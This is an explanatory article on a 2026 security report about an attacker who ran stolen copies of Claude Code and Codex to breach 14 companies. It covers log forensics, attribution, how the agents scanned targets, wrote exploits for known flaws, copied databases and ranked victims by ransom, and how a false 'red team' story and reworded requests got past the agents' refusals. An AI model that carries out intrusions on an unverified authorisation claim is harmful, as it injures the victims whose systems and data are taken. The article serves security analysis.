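# The June 2026 report on an amateur who used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies

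## The report and the evidence behind it

In the first half of 2026, an attacker with little technical skill used two AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. An agent is an AI model that can run commands, read and write files, and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The attacker gave most of the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a smaller share to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OALABS made the case public on 16 June 2026 in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a report based on more than 1,000 agent sessions from a hacked server. The attacker's recorded activity goes back to February 2026. Some of the collected files are older because the attacker was running a stolen copy of Claude Code that contained its previous owner's work.

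OALABS, or Open Analysis, is a group of security researchers. One member, who signs an editor's note in the report as Sergei, is a professional reverse engineer, someone who takes finished software apart to find out how it works. The group had earlier investigated the leaked playbook of Conti, a criminal operation that locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them. Its members use AI models for security work, and Sergei argues in the note against stricter blocks on such work. This is relevant to the report's opinions on policy but has little bearing on the log entries.

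### How the record reached OALABS

The server belonged to someone the researchers describe only as a friend of OALABS. The attacker had broken into it and used it as a staging host, a computer from which to attack others, so anyone tracing the attacks would be led to the server's owner. The owner noticed the intrusion and, before cleaning the machine, downloaded the attacker's working directory, the folder that held the attacker's files and agents. The owner then shared the copy with the researchers, as Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) also recounts. OALABS dates the first contact to "earlier this month", so the analysis took about two weeks at most.

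VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the owner handed over the compromised host itself. OALABS's first-hand account, which is more reliable, describes a directory. A whole machine could also have held the operating system's own logs, records of network connections and traces of deleted files. The researchers therefore had a detailed record of what the agents did, but fewer ways to check it against other evidence.

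The attacker had installed complete copies of both agents on a hacked server and was operating them remotely, so the evidence accumulated on a machine the attacker did not own. Attackers often use a hacked server only as a relay, passing traffic through it to hide the traffic's origin, and the owner of a relay would have found little to download.

### What an agent leaves on the machine

If someone asks a chatbot why a website is down, it suggests causes for the person to check. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex instead opens the site's files, runs a test, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the test again. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, describe this as a loop. The agent takes in a request, chooses a next step, carries it out with a tool such as the command line, and adds the result to the information the model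 uses in the next round. One short instruction can start many rounds.

The model runs on the servers of Anthropic or OpenAI, while the agent program runs on the user's own computer or server, where it sends text to the model, carries out the commands that come back and keeps its records. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores a transcript of each session on the user's machine so that the user can resume the session later. Anthropic says the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. The text is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Codex keeps similar files in folders sorted by date. Anyone who copies the right folder can read everything in it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot on a website would mostly have stayed with the company that runs it.

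These session logs gave OALABS the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any policy violations, which are blocks logged when a system judges that a request breaks the provider's rules. The directory also contained programs the models had written for the attacker and other files detailing the breaches.

The logged reasoning calls for more caution than the rest. OALABS describes it as the model's "internal monologue", but it is probably a summary. Gruber and Hilgert, who examined a different agent called OpenClaw, found that the agent program can only store what the model's provider sends back, and that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries instead of the verbatim text. Commands and their output are more reliable because the agent program handles both itself.

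According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, yet OALABS had sessions from before February. Someone may have changed the setting, or the older sessions may have been copied to archives that the automatic clean-up does not reach. In either case, the researchers counted only the sessions that survived, and the attacker may have run others.

### Reading more than 1,000 sessions

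Session logs are written for machines, and a single file can run to thousands of lines, with commands nested inside messages. The developer of *ai code sessions*, a program that turns these files into readable pages, calls the raw logs "practically useless for humans." Ready-made tools can search the logs. One, featured in *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (2026), indexes sessions from Codex, Claude Code and more than a dozen other coding tools together.

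OALABS researchers used Claude to develop their own log analysis tool, ASF Triage. They ran into several policy violations along the way, although they were investigating a crime. The tool could sort the sessions chronologically, and in that order the researchers saw a software developer's website projects followed by the attacker's work. They could then date the theft of the developer's copy of Claude to February. The sorting was essential because the developer and the attacker had used the same installation, and a hurried reader could easily have attributed one's sessions to the other.

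The researchers note the irony of using Claude to examine what Claude had done. A more practical worry is that a fault in the tool could distort the findings. If it skipped one type of entry, for instance, the count of policy violations would be too low. The researchers could guard against this by going back to the original text files, which readers of the report cannot do.

The figure of 1,000 is imprecise. OALABS writes "more than 1,000" both for all the sessions it collected and for the attacker's sessions alone, although the full collection also included the developer's older work. A session is one conversation with an agent, and it may cover a long intrusion or a single question about a CV, so the figure gives a rough idea of how much material there was but is a poor guide to how many attacks took place.

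### What the logs can and cannot prove

Session logs are strong evidence for the technical part of an intrusion because they contain what the attacker asked, what the agent ran and what came back. Gruber and Hilgert found that each command in OpenClaw's transcripts has an identifier, which appears again with the command's result and an error marker, so an investigator can match the two and see whether a step failed. Claude Code's transcripts also include command output. A reader can use these records to follow a break-in from the first scan to the exfiltration of data (copying it out of a system without permission), and can often tell whether the attacker ordered a step or the agent arrived at it from a vaguer request.

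An agent's own account of its success is much weaker evidence. According to Help Net Security, Claude drafted a report on each successful target describing how it had gained access. Records in the log that came from a company's database would support such a claim, but without them the model may be mistaken, or the target may have been a decoy. This affects any count of victims, because attempts can far outnumber successes. Anthropic reported that attackers in a September 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and got into a small number of them.

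The logs also don't cover what happened away from the server. If the attacker sold data by phone or a victim quietly paid, there would be no entry because no agent took part. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the sessions confirms that the attacker made money from the stolen data, but the attacker may have done so elsewhere. The logs don't include the victims' side either, such as whether any company noticed the intrusion.

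The logs also can't show whether the attacker had permission. The attacker told the agents that the work was part of a red team exercise, an attack that an organisation allows on its own systems to test its defences. The testers then report the weaknesses they found. The commands in a real exercise and in a crime can be identical, and OALABS remarks that in many cases the only difference is who pays for the report.

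The choice of targets also does not show whether this was an attack or a legitimate security test. The agents used known flaws, which are software weaknesses that are already public and usually have a fix. Publicizing a flaw warns the software's users but also informs attackers, and users who have not installed the fix are exposed. Honest testers look for known flaws too. The circumstances show that this was an attack. The attacker was working from a hacked server with a stolen copy of Claude, and asked how much ransom the information from several companies might bring, an estimate that a legitimate client would not need.

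Claude Code's logs have "no integrity protection", according to *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on their use as evidence. An intruder who controls the machine can change or delete them, and Claude Code cannot detect this. Deletion is the more realistic concern here. Wholesale forgery is hard to believe because it would have meant inventing more than 1,000 sessions. But an attacker deleting evidence would surely have started with the personal documents, which were still in the files. Re-running the attacker's prompts would not show whether the files had been altered because, as Gruber and Hilgert stress, an agent may take different steps when given the same inputs.

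Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, has since studied similar records. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the files online by accident. Because such records come from people who made mistakes, more careful attackers are largely absent from them. The OALABS logs are therefore a good source on how one person worked, but not on how typical that person was.

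### What OALABS published

The report analyzes the logs and describes how the attacker obtained and used the agents. It quotes from the evidence and ends with a timeline of events after the compromise. OALABS writes that it recovered the full logs, and neither Help Net Security nor VPNCentral mentions a public release. *Mythos Buster*, an opinion post from flyingpenguin, states that OALABS "published the full session logs on June 16", but this is very probably a misreading.

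Publishing the full logs would also have done serious harm. They contain everything that passed through a tool, so they would have exposed stolen passwords and company data, along with the private projects of the developer whose copy of Claude the attacker took. They would probably have identified the victims as well. The press accounts name neither the 14 companies nor the attacker, although the researchers had found a full name in the sessions.

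OALABS acted responsibly in withholding the logs, but this makes its findings harder to check. The press coverage is not a second source. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, for example, credits Help Net Security, which worked from the OALABS report. Readers depend on OALABS's reading of files that only it and the server's owner are known to hold, both for the number of companies breached and for what the agents did.

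## How the attacker ran stolen copies of Claude and exposed himself

The copy of Claude Code that the server's owner downloaded had already been on at least two other machines. Its first user was a software developer who ran it remotely on a server rented from the hosting company Hetzner, using it for website design and other harmless projects. OALABS traced this history partly from the dates of the files. The copy contained session logs and other material from projects active months before the attack, which a new installation would not have.

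### From the developer's server to the staging host

An intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. On 16 February, according to OALABS, "the entire Claude server" went to a machine at another hosting company, Vultr. OALABS calls that machine "attacker-controlled", which could mean that the attacker rented it or that he had hacked it too. The difference would matter to the police because, if he rented it, Vultr would have payment and contact details for him.

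The installation later reached the server of OALABS's friend. The press accounts give no date for this, but it must have happened between 16 February and June, when the friend contacted the researchers.

OALABS says it knows about the February events "because Claude was used in the compromise" and the session logs recorded the activity. The attacker had to reach the developer's server before he could give orders to an agent running there, so he most likely got in by other means, found Claude Code already installed and had it do some of the work that followed, perhaps including the copying. The agent would then have logged his orders alongside the developer's, which fits OALABS's statement that the two were using the same instance. Alternatively, he may have attacked the server with a Claude installation he had stolen earlier from someone else.

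How he first got in is less clear. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, includes an image from the OALABS report with a caption about credentials shared with Claude, exposed services and weak passwords. Servers are often compromised this way, but the caption doesn't identify the machine.

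The February dates help identify who ran each session. Sessions from before 2 February should all be the developer's. Either person could have run those from the next two weeks. After 16 February there were two copies of the installation, and the developer's new work would have stayed on the original server while the attacker's accumulated on the second copy.

### Why a copied agent still works

When someone logs in to Claude Code or Codex, the provider sends back a token, a long string of characters that serves as proof of the login. The agent saves the token in a file and sends it with later requests, so the user doesn't have to type a password each time. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of the files that coding agents leave on a computer, lists access tokens, refresh tokens and account identifiers among the data an agent may store. An access token typically expires fairly soon,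 and a refresh token lets the program get a new one without another login. The agent's settings may also contain cloud passwords and API keys, codes that let a program use a paid service directly.

Anyone who copies these files to another computer can present the same token, and the provider will treat them as a user who has already logged in. A strong password or a code sent to the owner's phone doesn't help, because the provider asks for those only at login. The access can last until the owner or the provider cancels it. The copy also includes the owner's history, because transcripts are stored with the agent. The attacker could have read the developer's old conversations and any passwords or client details in them. According to HEAL Security, the attacker repeatedly copied whole installations, "including tokens and full history", to servers he did not fully control, which gave the owner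 of each server the chance to read everything he had done.

The attacker could therefore have run Claude without his own account, but it isn't clear whose he used. It was most likely the developer's, at least in February, because the two shared an installation. The attacker could later have logged in to a different account or added an API key taken from another victim. The press reports don't identify who paid. flyingpenguin refers to an "API-subscription attacker", but he didn't need to buy a subscription while a stolen login worked. If he used the developer's subscription, the developer would have paid the usual fixed fee and might have noticed only that the usage limit ran out sooner. If he used an API key, the bill would normally have grown with use.

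The press accounts also don't mention the developer noticing anything. The developer could have found unfamiliar sessions among the saved conversations, but only by looking. *Signing in without actually signing in*, an article by the login-security company Okta about the theft of AI accounts, reports that some providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. There is no report that Anthropic or OpenAI did so in this case. The only owner known to have noticed an intrusion is OALABS's friend, who had lost control of a server, not an AI account.

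### The other stolen installations

The attacker's folder also contained other stolen Claude installations, which Help Net Security says were packed in 7-Zip archives. The researchers took them as a sign that he routinely hijacked other people's agents and reused them. This is reasonable, since someone who had just stumbled on the developer's copy would have had little reason to collect and store more.

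The evidence for reuse is much stronger for the developer's installation than for the others. An archive shows that the attacker had a copy, but not that he ran it. The press accounts don't include the number of archives or whether the logins inside them still worked. He may not have stolen all the archives himself. Okta describes a market in login secrets for AI accounts, which sellers get mostly from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and tokens from infected computers.

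Spare installations would have been useful to him because an owner or provider can cut off a stolen login at any time. They also offered some cover, since an Anthropic investigation into suspicious activity on the developer's account would have led to the developer first. In another case, described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims.

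### The CV and the home address

*AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the attacker worked from a hacked server to avoid being traced. But he then gave the agents the information the server was supposed to hide. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education history and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

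The second mistake may have happened when an agent looking for an intruder listed the addresses connected to the machine and the attacker told it which one was his. HEAL Security reports that Codex helped him examine suspicious inbound connections, so he probably told Codex.

The address and what Help Net Security calls "other corroborating evidence" led the researchers to believe that he is a young man based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The press accounts don't identify the other evidence.

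The CV is the most detailed clue, but also the easiest to attribute to the wrong person. The same files held the work of a software developer, who could just as easily have asked Claude to improve a CV, and the archives may have held other owners' histories. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, writes that the attacker had the CV edited before he "went on a hacking spree". This probably means before most of the break-ins. If the editing came before 2 February, though, the CV is almost certainly the developer's, because the attacker didn't yet have the installation. A session date after 16 February would remove most of the doubt, but the press accounts give no date.

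The IP address is better evidence of location. An address in a server's records may belong to a relay used for hiding, but here the user said it was his home. Even so, an address identifies a connection and not the person using it, and services that match addresses to places are less reliable for cities than for countries. There is again a risk of confusing the two users, because the developer's server had been hacked and a developer investigating the break-in might have said the same thing.

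OALABS could check this against the dates, and its researchers had taken care to separate the developer's sessions from the attacker's, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the possibility. If a CV from one session and a home address from another both point to Addis Ababa, and both sessions belong among the attacks, coincidence is unlikely. The attacker could have planted a false CV, but he would have needed to expect someone to get hold of the folder, and the rest of his behaviour shows no such foresight.

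Two sources therefore support the location, but his age and sex may depend on the CV alone. Dates of study would give a rough age, and a first name usually indicates sex. Some of the press coverage is more definite than the researchers were. TechRadar reports that the IP address "showed" he was in Addis Ababa, and Kashif calls him "a young man from Ethiopia". The researchers concluded where he is based, which may not be where he is from.

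Personal slips like these are becoming more important for identifying attackers. Investigators have often judged who was responsible partly by the quality of the tools and methods used. According to Anthropic's September report, sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI has improved every part of an attack. Here Claude wrote most of the code, so investigators would have learned little from it about the person giving the orders.

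### The hours of activity

flyingpenguin writes that the attacker's activity "mapped cleanly to Addis Ababa business hours". The post doesn't give the hours themselves, and neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar mentions them, so readers can't judge how close the match was.

Even a close match with office hours in Addis Ababa would be weak evidence that he was there, because Nairobi, Istanbul, Moscow and Riyadh keep the same time. The hours would make some places less likely. In New York, for instance, he would have been working through much of the night, though people who break into computers may well do that.

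The times can also mislead because an agent can keep working long after its user has walked away. Prompt times are better evidence of a person's daily schedule than command times, but an analyst has to exclude the developer's prompts first. Without the CV and the IP address, the hours would be nearly useless for finding the attacker.

### One attacker or several

The title of the OALABS report refers to "Hackers", but its text describes a single "attacker". The developer had no part in the hacking, so counting the developer as a second hacker doesn't explain the plural. The title may present the case as an example of what hackers now do.

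HEAL Security's article adds to the confusion by mentioning "résumés" and "real names". Several CVs with different names would strongly suggest a group, but when the article turns to this case, it describes "an attacker" and then calls that person "they", so the plurals are probably a grammatical slip. Help Net Security and TechRadar both describe one CV with one name.

The amount of work doesn't require a group either. There were more than 1,000 sessions between early February and early June, an average of eight or nine a day. One person could easily manage that, especially with agents doing most of the work. The average is rough, because some of the sessions may have been the developer's and the attacker may have been much busier in some weeks than others.

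Still, the logs don't rule out a second person. They record what was typed but not who typed it, so two people sharing access to the server could look like one. Simultaneous sessions wouldn't prove that there were two, because one user can run several agents at once. Records of who connected to the server, and from where, would be more useful, but the agents' logs don't include them. Other people may also have helped without using the agents, for example by selling him a stolen login. The best reading is that one person directed the agents, possibly with help that the logs don't show.

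### No arrest made public

The press coverage reports no arrest or charge. Help Net Security covered the case on 17 June and Kashif on 24 June, and Ahmed's article of 5 August still didn't name the hacker.

Police may be investigating anyway, as they often keep a case quiet until they have made an arrest. This one would probably involve several countries. Police could go further than OALABS in checking who he is. An internet provider may be able to match the home address to a customer, and Vultr may know who paid for the server that received the developer's Claude. Companies generally give such records to the police, not to private researchers. The press accounts don't say whether OALABS passed on the name it found.

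## How the work was divided between the attacker and the agents

The attacker told the agents what he wanted and mostly left them to work out how to get it. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying he used "vague, low-skill prompts", which left Claude to fill in the gaps. But he contributed more than prompts, and the short ones quoted in the press show little of his other work.

### What the attacker supplied

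The prompt that appears most often in the coverage is "recon this". Recon, short for reconnaissance, means gathering information about a target before attacking it. In another example, from HEAL Security, the attacker asked for command-line access to a machine. He didn't specify a method in either prompt. Ahmed and Kashif both mention that the prompts were full of typos. A conventional scanning program rejects a misspelled command, but a language model can usually guess what the user meant.

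An agent can work out what "this" refers to from earlier messages in the session or from files in its working folder, so a two-word prompt may follow a long list of addresses. VPNCentral lists targets, goals and credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) among what the attacker provided. According to HEAL Security, the targets came as ranges of internet addresses, domain names and queries for a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines.

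The press accounts don't explain where he got the credentials. He may have bought them or found them in earlier break-ins. Claude collected passwords and API keys from the systems it entered, so some of the credentials he supplied in later sessions may have been among those.

One prompt quoted by HEAL Security also covered three targets at once and told Claude not to stop for approval. Such an instruction can keep the model from pausing to ask whether to go on, but Claude Code also has separate permission controls, which by default require the user's approval for many kinds of command. The coverage doesn't include his settings. Under the defaults, he would have been at the keyboard approving steps he may not have understood, but if he had turned the controls off, Claude could have worked for long stretches while he did something else.

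The attacker presented all of this as an authorised red team exercise. Kashif reports that, according to OALABS, the attacker may have used another AI agent to write some of the prompts for Claude. The article doesn't give the researchers' reasons, but polished prompts would have stood out among the misspelled ones. If the researchers are right, the prompts don't reflect only the attacker's own work.

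### From the choice of target to the break-in

The attacker decided where to look, but he didn't necessarily choose each company. A range of addresses can include many unrelated organisations' machines, and a search query can return anyone who runs a particular program. In those cases, what Claude found determined which machines were worth attacking. If he typed in a company's domain name, he chose that company himself. The press accounts don't give the number of companies he picked by name, so it isn't clear whether he wanted to attack these 14 in particular or attacked whichever ones turned out to be open.

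Claude carried out the survey, listing the services each machine offered to the internet, which can include websites, databases and remote login programs. HEAL Security reports that Claude needed only basic command-line tools for this. Since "recon this" doesn't specify what to look for, Claude also decided which services deserved a closer look.

Claude then searched for known flaws in those services. HEAL Security describes it researching flaws whenever it came across an interesting service, while VPNCentral writes that the attacker "pushed it toward known vulnerabilities". The accounts may both be right, since he may have told Claude to look for known flaws in some sessions and left that decision to it in others. Neither account describes him telling Claude which flaw to use.

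In a misspelled prompt quoted by flyingpenguin, he told Claude to say, before writing its report, whether an attacker had "a chance of getting a shell", meaning command-line access to the target. He was evidently supervising the session closely enough to want an answer before the write-up. But he was asking the agent for a judgement that an experienced intruder would have made from the survey results.

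Claude got in by writing exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and running it against the target. HEAL Security reports that it did so "with little additional guidance". Many criminals use AI only to write code. Cisco Talos identified three kinds of activity in its collection of prompt logs, including the use of AI as "a malicious software engineer", which sometimes produced very sophisticated code. A person with code but no experience still has to run it, understand the error messages and fix whatever went wrong. An agent can do all of this in the same session, which was probably more useful to a beginner than the code itself.

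Some of the break-ins may not have needed an exploit, because the attacker had credentials he could give Claude. In those cases he would have supplied the most important part, the login, and Claude would only have had to check that it worked. The coverage doesn't break down the 14 breaches by method of entry.

### Searching and copying the data

Once Claude had confirmed that it had access, the attacker pushed it to continue, according to HEAL Security. Claude then looked for credentials, API keys, databases, administrators' login sessions, invoices and financial records, according to VPNCentral. It also built profiles of users, examined the addresses from which administrators connected and mapped possible routes to other systems. A beginner might not have known to ask for the last two. But the press accounts don't quote the prompts that came before this work, so the attacker could have requested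 it, perhaps with wording from another AI.

Claude copied entire production databases, the live ones that a company's services depend on, to a machine the attacker controlled, where it could analyze them later. Copying everything requires less judgement than selecting the valuable parts, but it is riskier because a victim can more easily notice a large transfer. It isn't clear whether the attacker ordered complete copies or Claude chose to make them, though someone with the full logs could probably tell.

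The attacker often seems to have stepped in between stages, for example to send Claude from the break-in to the search for data. But VPNCentral reports that once Claude had accepted his description of the job, it could continue through several stages of an intrusion. The instruction covering three targets also suggests that he sometimes expected Claude to work from start to finish without him.

### The "PENTEST-REPORT" files

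For each target breached, Claude wrote a file labelled "PENTEST-REPORT". A pentest, or penetration test, is an authorised security test that ends with a report to the client.

The reports described how Claude had gained access and what sensitive data it had found. According to HEAL Security, they also included an inventory of credentials. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that the reports put a dollar value on the data, although VPNCentral writes that only some of the reports did. None of these accounts mentions advice on fixing the security flaws, which is what a real client would need most.

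The attacker knew a report was coming, because the misspelled prompt mentions it. He may have asked for one each time, or Claude may have offered it as the usual last step of the job he had described. Either way, Claude wrote the reports, and their name and format are what one would expect from an agent that had accepted the red team story.

The files would have been useful to him in several ways, though the coverage doesn't describe him using them in any of these ways. They summarised break-ins that he might not have been able to follow from the commands. A new session doesn't automatically include everything from an old one, so a file with the route and the passwords would also have let him, or an agent, return to a victim weeks later. Someone buying access to the company would want much the same information.

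They are less useful for counting victims. HEAL Security reports one file for each compromised host, and a company can have many hosts.

In an earlier extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, a criminal used Claude Code for similar stages and then had it write ransom notes, according to VPNCentral's account of an Anthropic report. The press accounts of the 14-company case don't describe either agent writing to a victim. In those accounts, the agents' work ended with files that the attacker kept for himself.

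### Old flaws and the claim of sophistication

Claude very probably didn't find new flaws for the attacker. Help Net Security writes that the attacker used it to build "custom exploits based on discovered vulnerabilities", which could suggest otherwise, but OALABS puts this work under the heading "N-Day Exploit Development", and an N-day is a known flaw. Most of the flaws that HEAL Security names had been public for two to four years when the attacks began.

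Known flaws are much easier to use than new ones because someone has already found them and published the hard part of the research. Claude recognised which flaw applied to which machine and made an attack work there. The attacker apparently lacked the skill to do this, but it is ordinary work for a professional security tester.

HEAL Security calls attacks of this kind "complex, multi-stage". The second term fits this case better than the first, because each of the many stages described in the press is standard in intrusions. It is unusual, however, for a beginner to get through all of them. VPNCentral may well be right to warn that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attempts to exploit it, but this case is poor evidence for that, because the companies had had years to install the fixes. A company that kept its software up to date would have been safe from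 these particular exploits, though not from a stolen password.

### What Codex did

OALABS writes that the attacker used Codex "to a limited extent". Much of that use was research. He asked about access brokers, who break into companies and sell the access to other criminals, and how that market works. This helped him understand what he might do with a hacked company but involved no contact with a victim's computers.

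VPNCentral also lists "report review" among Codex's tasks, without specifying the reports. They may have been Claude's "PENTEST-REPORT" files. If so, the attacker was using Codex to check Claude's work, which he couldn't check himself.

His other use for Codex was checking his machines for intruders, a routine task for security staff. He may have taken some of these machines from other people.

The split doesn't prove that Claude was the better hacker. Codex refused some direct requests involving live targets, and HEAL Security reports that it tended to turn down more of the direct hacking tasks than Claude did, so the attacker may have tried Codex for break-ins and given up. He may also have had more access to Claude, since he had collected several stolen Claude installations and the press accounts don't mention a similar stock of Codex ones. A fair comparison would require giving both agents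 the same targets and prompts, and there is no sign that he did this systematically.

### Which models the agents used

Claude Code can run with different versions of Claude. In a sentence about the attacker's sessions as a whole, OALABS names the models as opus-4.5, from Anthropic's Opus line of Claude models, and gpt-5.2-codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made for coding. Like OALABS, flyingpenguin gives Opus 4.5, but Kashif mentions Claude Opus without a number.

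Newer versions of both were available for nearly the whole period. AI Frontier's *Week 6, 2026* (2026), a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the sixth week of the year, which began on 2 February, the day of the break-in at the developer's server. Some of the later sessions could therefore have used Opus 4.6, but the statement from OALABS supports only the use of Opus 4.5.

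The coverage doesn't explain why the attacker stayed with the older model. He was running a copy of somebody else's installation, so he may have inherited the previous owner's choice of model and never changed it.

Whether the models count as outdated depends on the date of comparison. Sergei, writing in June, puts them "at least one generation behind" the leading models, and flyingpenguin counts three generations between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. In early February, however, Opus 4.5 had only just stopped being the newest Opus. The attacker began with nearly the best model Anthropic sold to the public, and newer models overtook it while he was using it.

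flyingpenguin also suggests that he probably wouldn't have tried without the publicity around Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model that only selected companies could use. The dates don't fit. Kashif places the announcement of Mythos in April, about two months after the first recorded attacks.

### Did the agents do "all the legwork"?

In the passage that Help Net Security quotes, the researchers write that the agent supplied "much of the structure and technical execution", and they limit their remark about vague prompts to "many cases". Other accounts make stronger claims. According to TechRadar's headline, the agents "did all the legwork". Kashif writes that they "did all the hacking without much user input", and flyingpenguin that the model breached the companies "on autopilot".

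These descriptions mix two measures of autonomy. One is the share of actions (commands, programs and file transfers) that the agents carried out. The other is the share of decisions that they made, such as whom to attack, which flaw to try and when to stop. The two shares can differ because an agent could carry out every action in an attack that a person had planned entirely.

Help Net Security reports, from the prompt history, that Claude drove almost all of the hacking. The history is strong evidence that Claude took a high share of the actions in work done through the agents, but it leaves out anything the attacker did without one, such as obtaining his first agent. It is therefore good evidence that Claude did far more than Codex, and weaker evidence that Claude did far more than the attacker. Still, his lack of skill makes extensive manual hacking unlikely.

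The press accounts also don't give a count of commands, though one exists for a comparable case. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* covers a lone hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security found 1,088 prompts and 5,317 resulting commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Claude Code ran around 75% of the remote commands sent to the agencies' computers. OALABS could count the agents' commands in the same way, but to calculate their share it would also need a record of what the attacker did by hand.

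Even an exact percentage would be weak evidence of who made the decisions, because a prompt that leads to five commands may be a detailed order or a simple "yes". It would also be a poor guide to what kind of person was in charge. In the September 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers used AI "to execute the cyberattacks themselves", and Anthropic has high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which is very different from a beginner who can't tell whether a break-in is possible.

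The published accounts suggest that the attacker set the goals and the range of targets, while Claude chose most of the methods, but they offer only examples and general statements. Measuring each one's share of the decisions would require sorting the important steps in the sessions into those the attacker ordered, those Claude proposed and he approved, and those Claude took without asking. OALABS could attempt this with the full logs.

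Approved proposals would be the hardest to classify. The attacker formally made the decision, but his approval meant little if he couldn't judge what he was approving. Other decisions would be missing altogether, such as a decision not to attack a company he had considered, if he made it without typing anything.

"All the legwork" is therefore fair if it means the technical labour that went through the agents, but "autopilot" is misleading because the attacker kept giving directions.

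### Where the attacker still mattered

Neither agent would have attacked anyone without the attacker. He decided to commit the crimes, chose the targets and obtained the agents by taking over other people's installations. When a safeguard blocked a request, he reworded it and tried again. This took little technical knowledge, but an attack could have ended there if he had given up.

The attacker was also persistent. He returned to the work repeatedly over about four months, and the total of more than 1,000 sessions averages about 70 for each of the 14 known victims. That average is very rough, because some sessions may have dealt with targets he never breached. Claude Code can also start helper agents with their own records, and if OALABS counted those as sessions, he started fewer of them himself.

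It is much harder to establish how often he failed, because the accounts of this case report 14 breached companies but not the number of attempts. Anthropic reported both attempts and successes for the espionage campaign. The accounts do report that he failed to steal a large sum in cryptocurrency, but he had already broken in when he tried.

The "PENTEST-REPORT" files can't show Claude's success rate, because Claude wrote them only for successful targets. The session logs should contain the failures, including exploits that didn't work and surveys that found nothing to attack. Until OALABS or someone else counts those failures, it is unclear whether Claude got into most of the systems it tried or only a tiny fraction of them.

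## Why the safeguards rarely stopped the work

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their agents to break into other people's systems. Yet in more than 1,000 sessions, OALABS found only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, so at most about 1% of sessions had one.

### What the count leaves out

The percentage is rough because OALABS's total may include the developer's sessions. If half the sessions in that total were the developer's, about 2% of the attacker's sessions could have had a block. Some of the attacker's sessions, such as the work on the CV, contained nothing worth blocking.

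A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that the agents blocked. The published accounts don't include the number of harmful requests, but one session can contain many, so that share may be well below 1%.

The count also misses many refusals, because the log doesn't necessarily record a policy violation when a model answers that it won't do something. VPNCentral reports that Codex refused to scan live targets without authorisation, to navigate the dark web and to print an API key. Codex logged only one violation, so at least two of these refusals are missing from the total. Claude may have refused requests too, since Help Net Security mentions the agent's "reluctance to execute hacking requests". OALABS could count the refusals by going through the agents' answers in the full logs.

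The nine-to-one split in blocks doesn't show that Claude was stricter, because the attacker gave Claude almost all of the hacking. The number of sessions for each agent isn't public. If Codex had run 50 of 1,000 sessions, for example, its one block would have made up 2% of them, about twice Claude's rate. Even with exact session numbers, one block would be too few for a comparison.

### A claim the agents couldn't check

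Help Net Security reports that the attacker usually overcame the agent's reluctance by claiming to do authorised testing or security research. He could make this claim easily, and the agents had no way of checking it. OALABS says he presented all his requests as part of an authorised red team exercise, which can't be literally true, because he also asked for help with a CV.

When an agent did block him, he usually reworded the request and carried on. flyingpenguin writes that this worked "every time", but Help Net Security says only that it worked in most cases. Most of the ten violations probably delayed him by only a few minutes, so they cannot be counted as ten prevented attacks.

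OALABS accepts that Opus 4.5 and gpt-5.2-codex may have been more willing to help because they were older models. The press accounts don't describe anyone trying the amateur's prompts on newer ones.

### Why questions about money stood out

Most of the blocks from both agents came late, when he asked how to make money from stolen data, according to researchers quoted by Help Net Security. That means at least six of the ten came at this stage, which leaves at most four for all the surveys, break-ins and copying at 14 companies, and for any attempts that failed.

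Questions about making money from the data were easier to recognise because they didn't fit his story. A company that hires testers wants to know how they got in and what they could reach. It may also want to know what a real breach would cost, which could explain why Claude was often willing to put a dollar value on the data. But no client pays testers to sell its data or demand a ransom for it, and the researchers say the agents often noticed this.

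The amateur still got much of what he wanted. In one session, after he described the question as research, Claude ranked several companies by the ransom they might pay. He eventually got a list of ways to profit.

The blocks also came too late to protect the data, which he had already copied. They could have been more useful as a warning about his earlier sessions, because someone who asks how to sell stolen data probably never had permission to take it. There is no report that a block led either provider to review those sessions.

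### The case against more refusals

The researchers don't call for stricter refusals, which they argue would also block honest testers. An agent can't tell from a request whether the user has the permission that separates a red team exercise from a crime. Defenders would lose a useful tool, but criminals could switch to an open-weight model with little loss, since anyone can download one and run it without the developer's supervision.

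The first part of this argument holds for single commands but is less convincing for a whole job. Testers normally agree on a list of targets with the client and usually need only enough data to prove they got in. This attacker had Claude copy entire production databases. Someone reviewing his sessions together would have had reason to doubt him even before he mentioned money.

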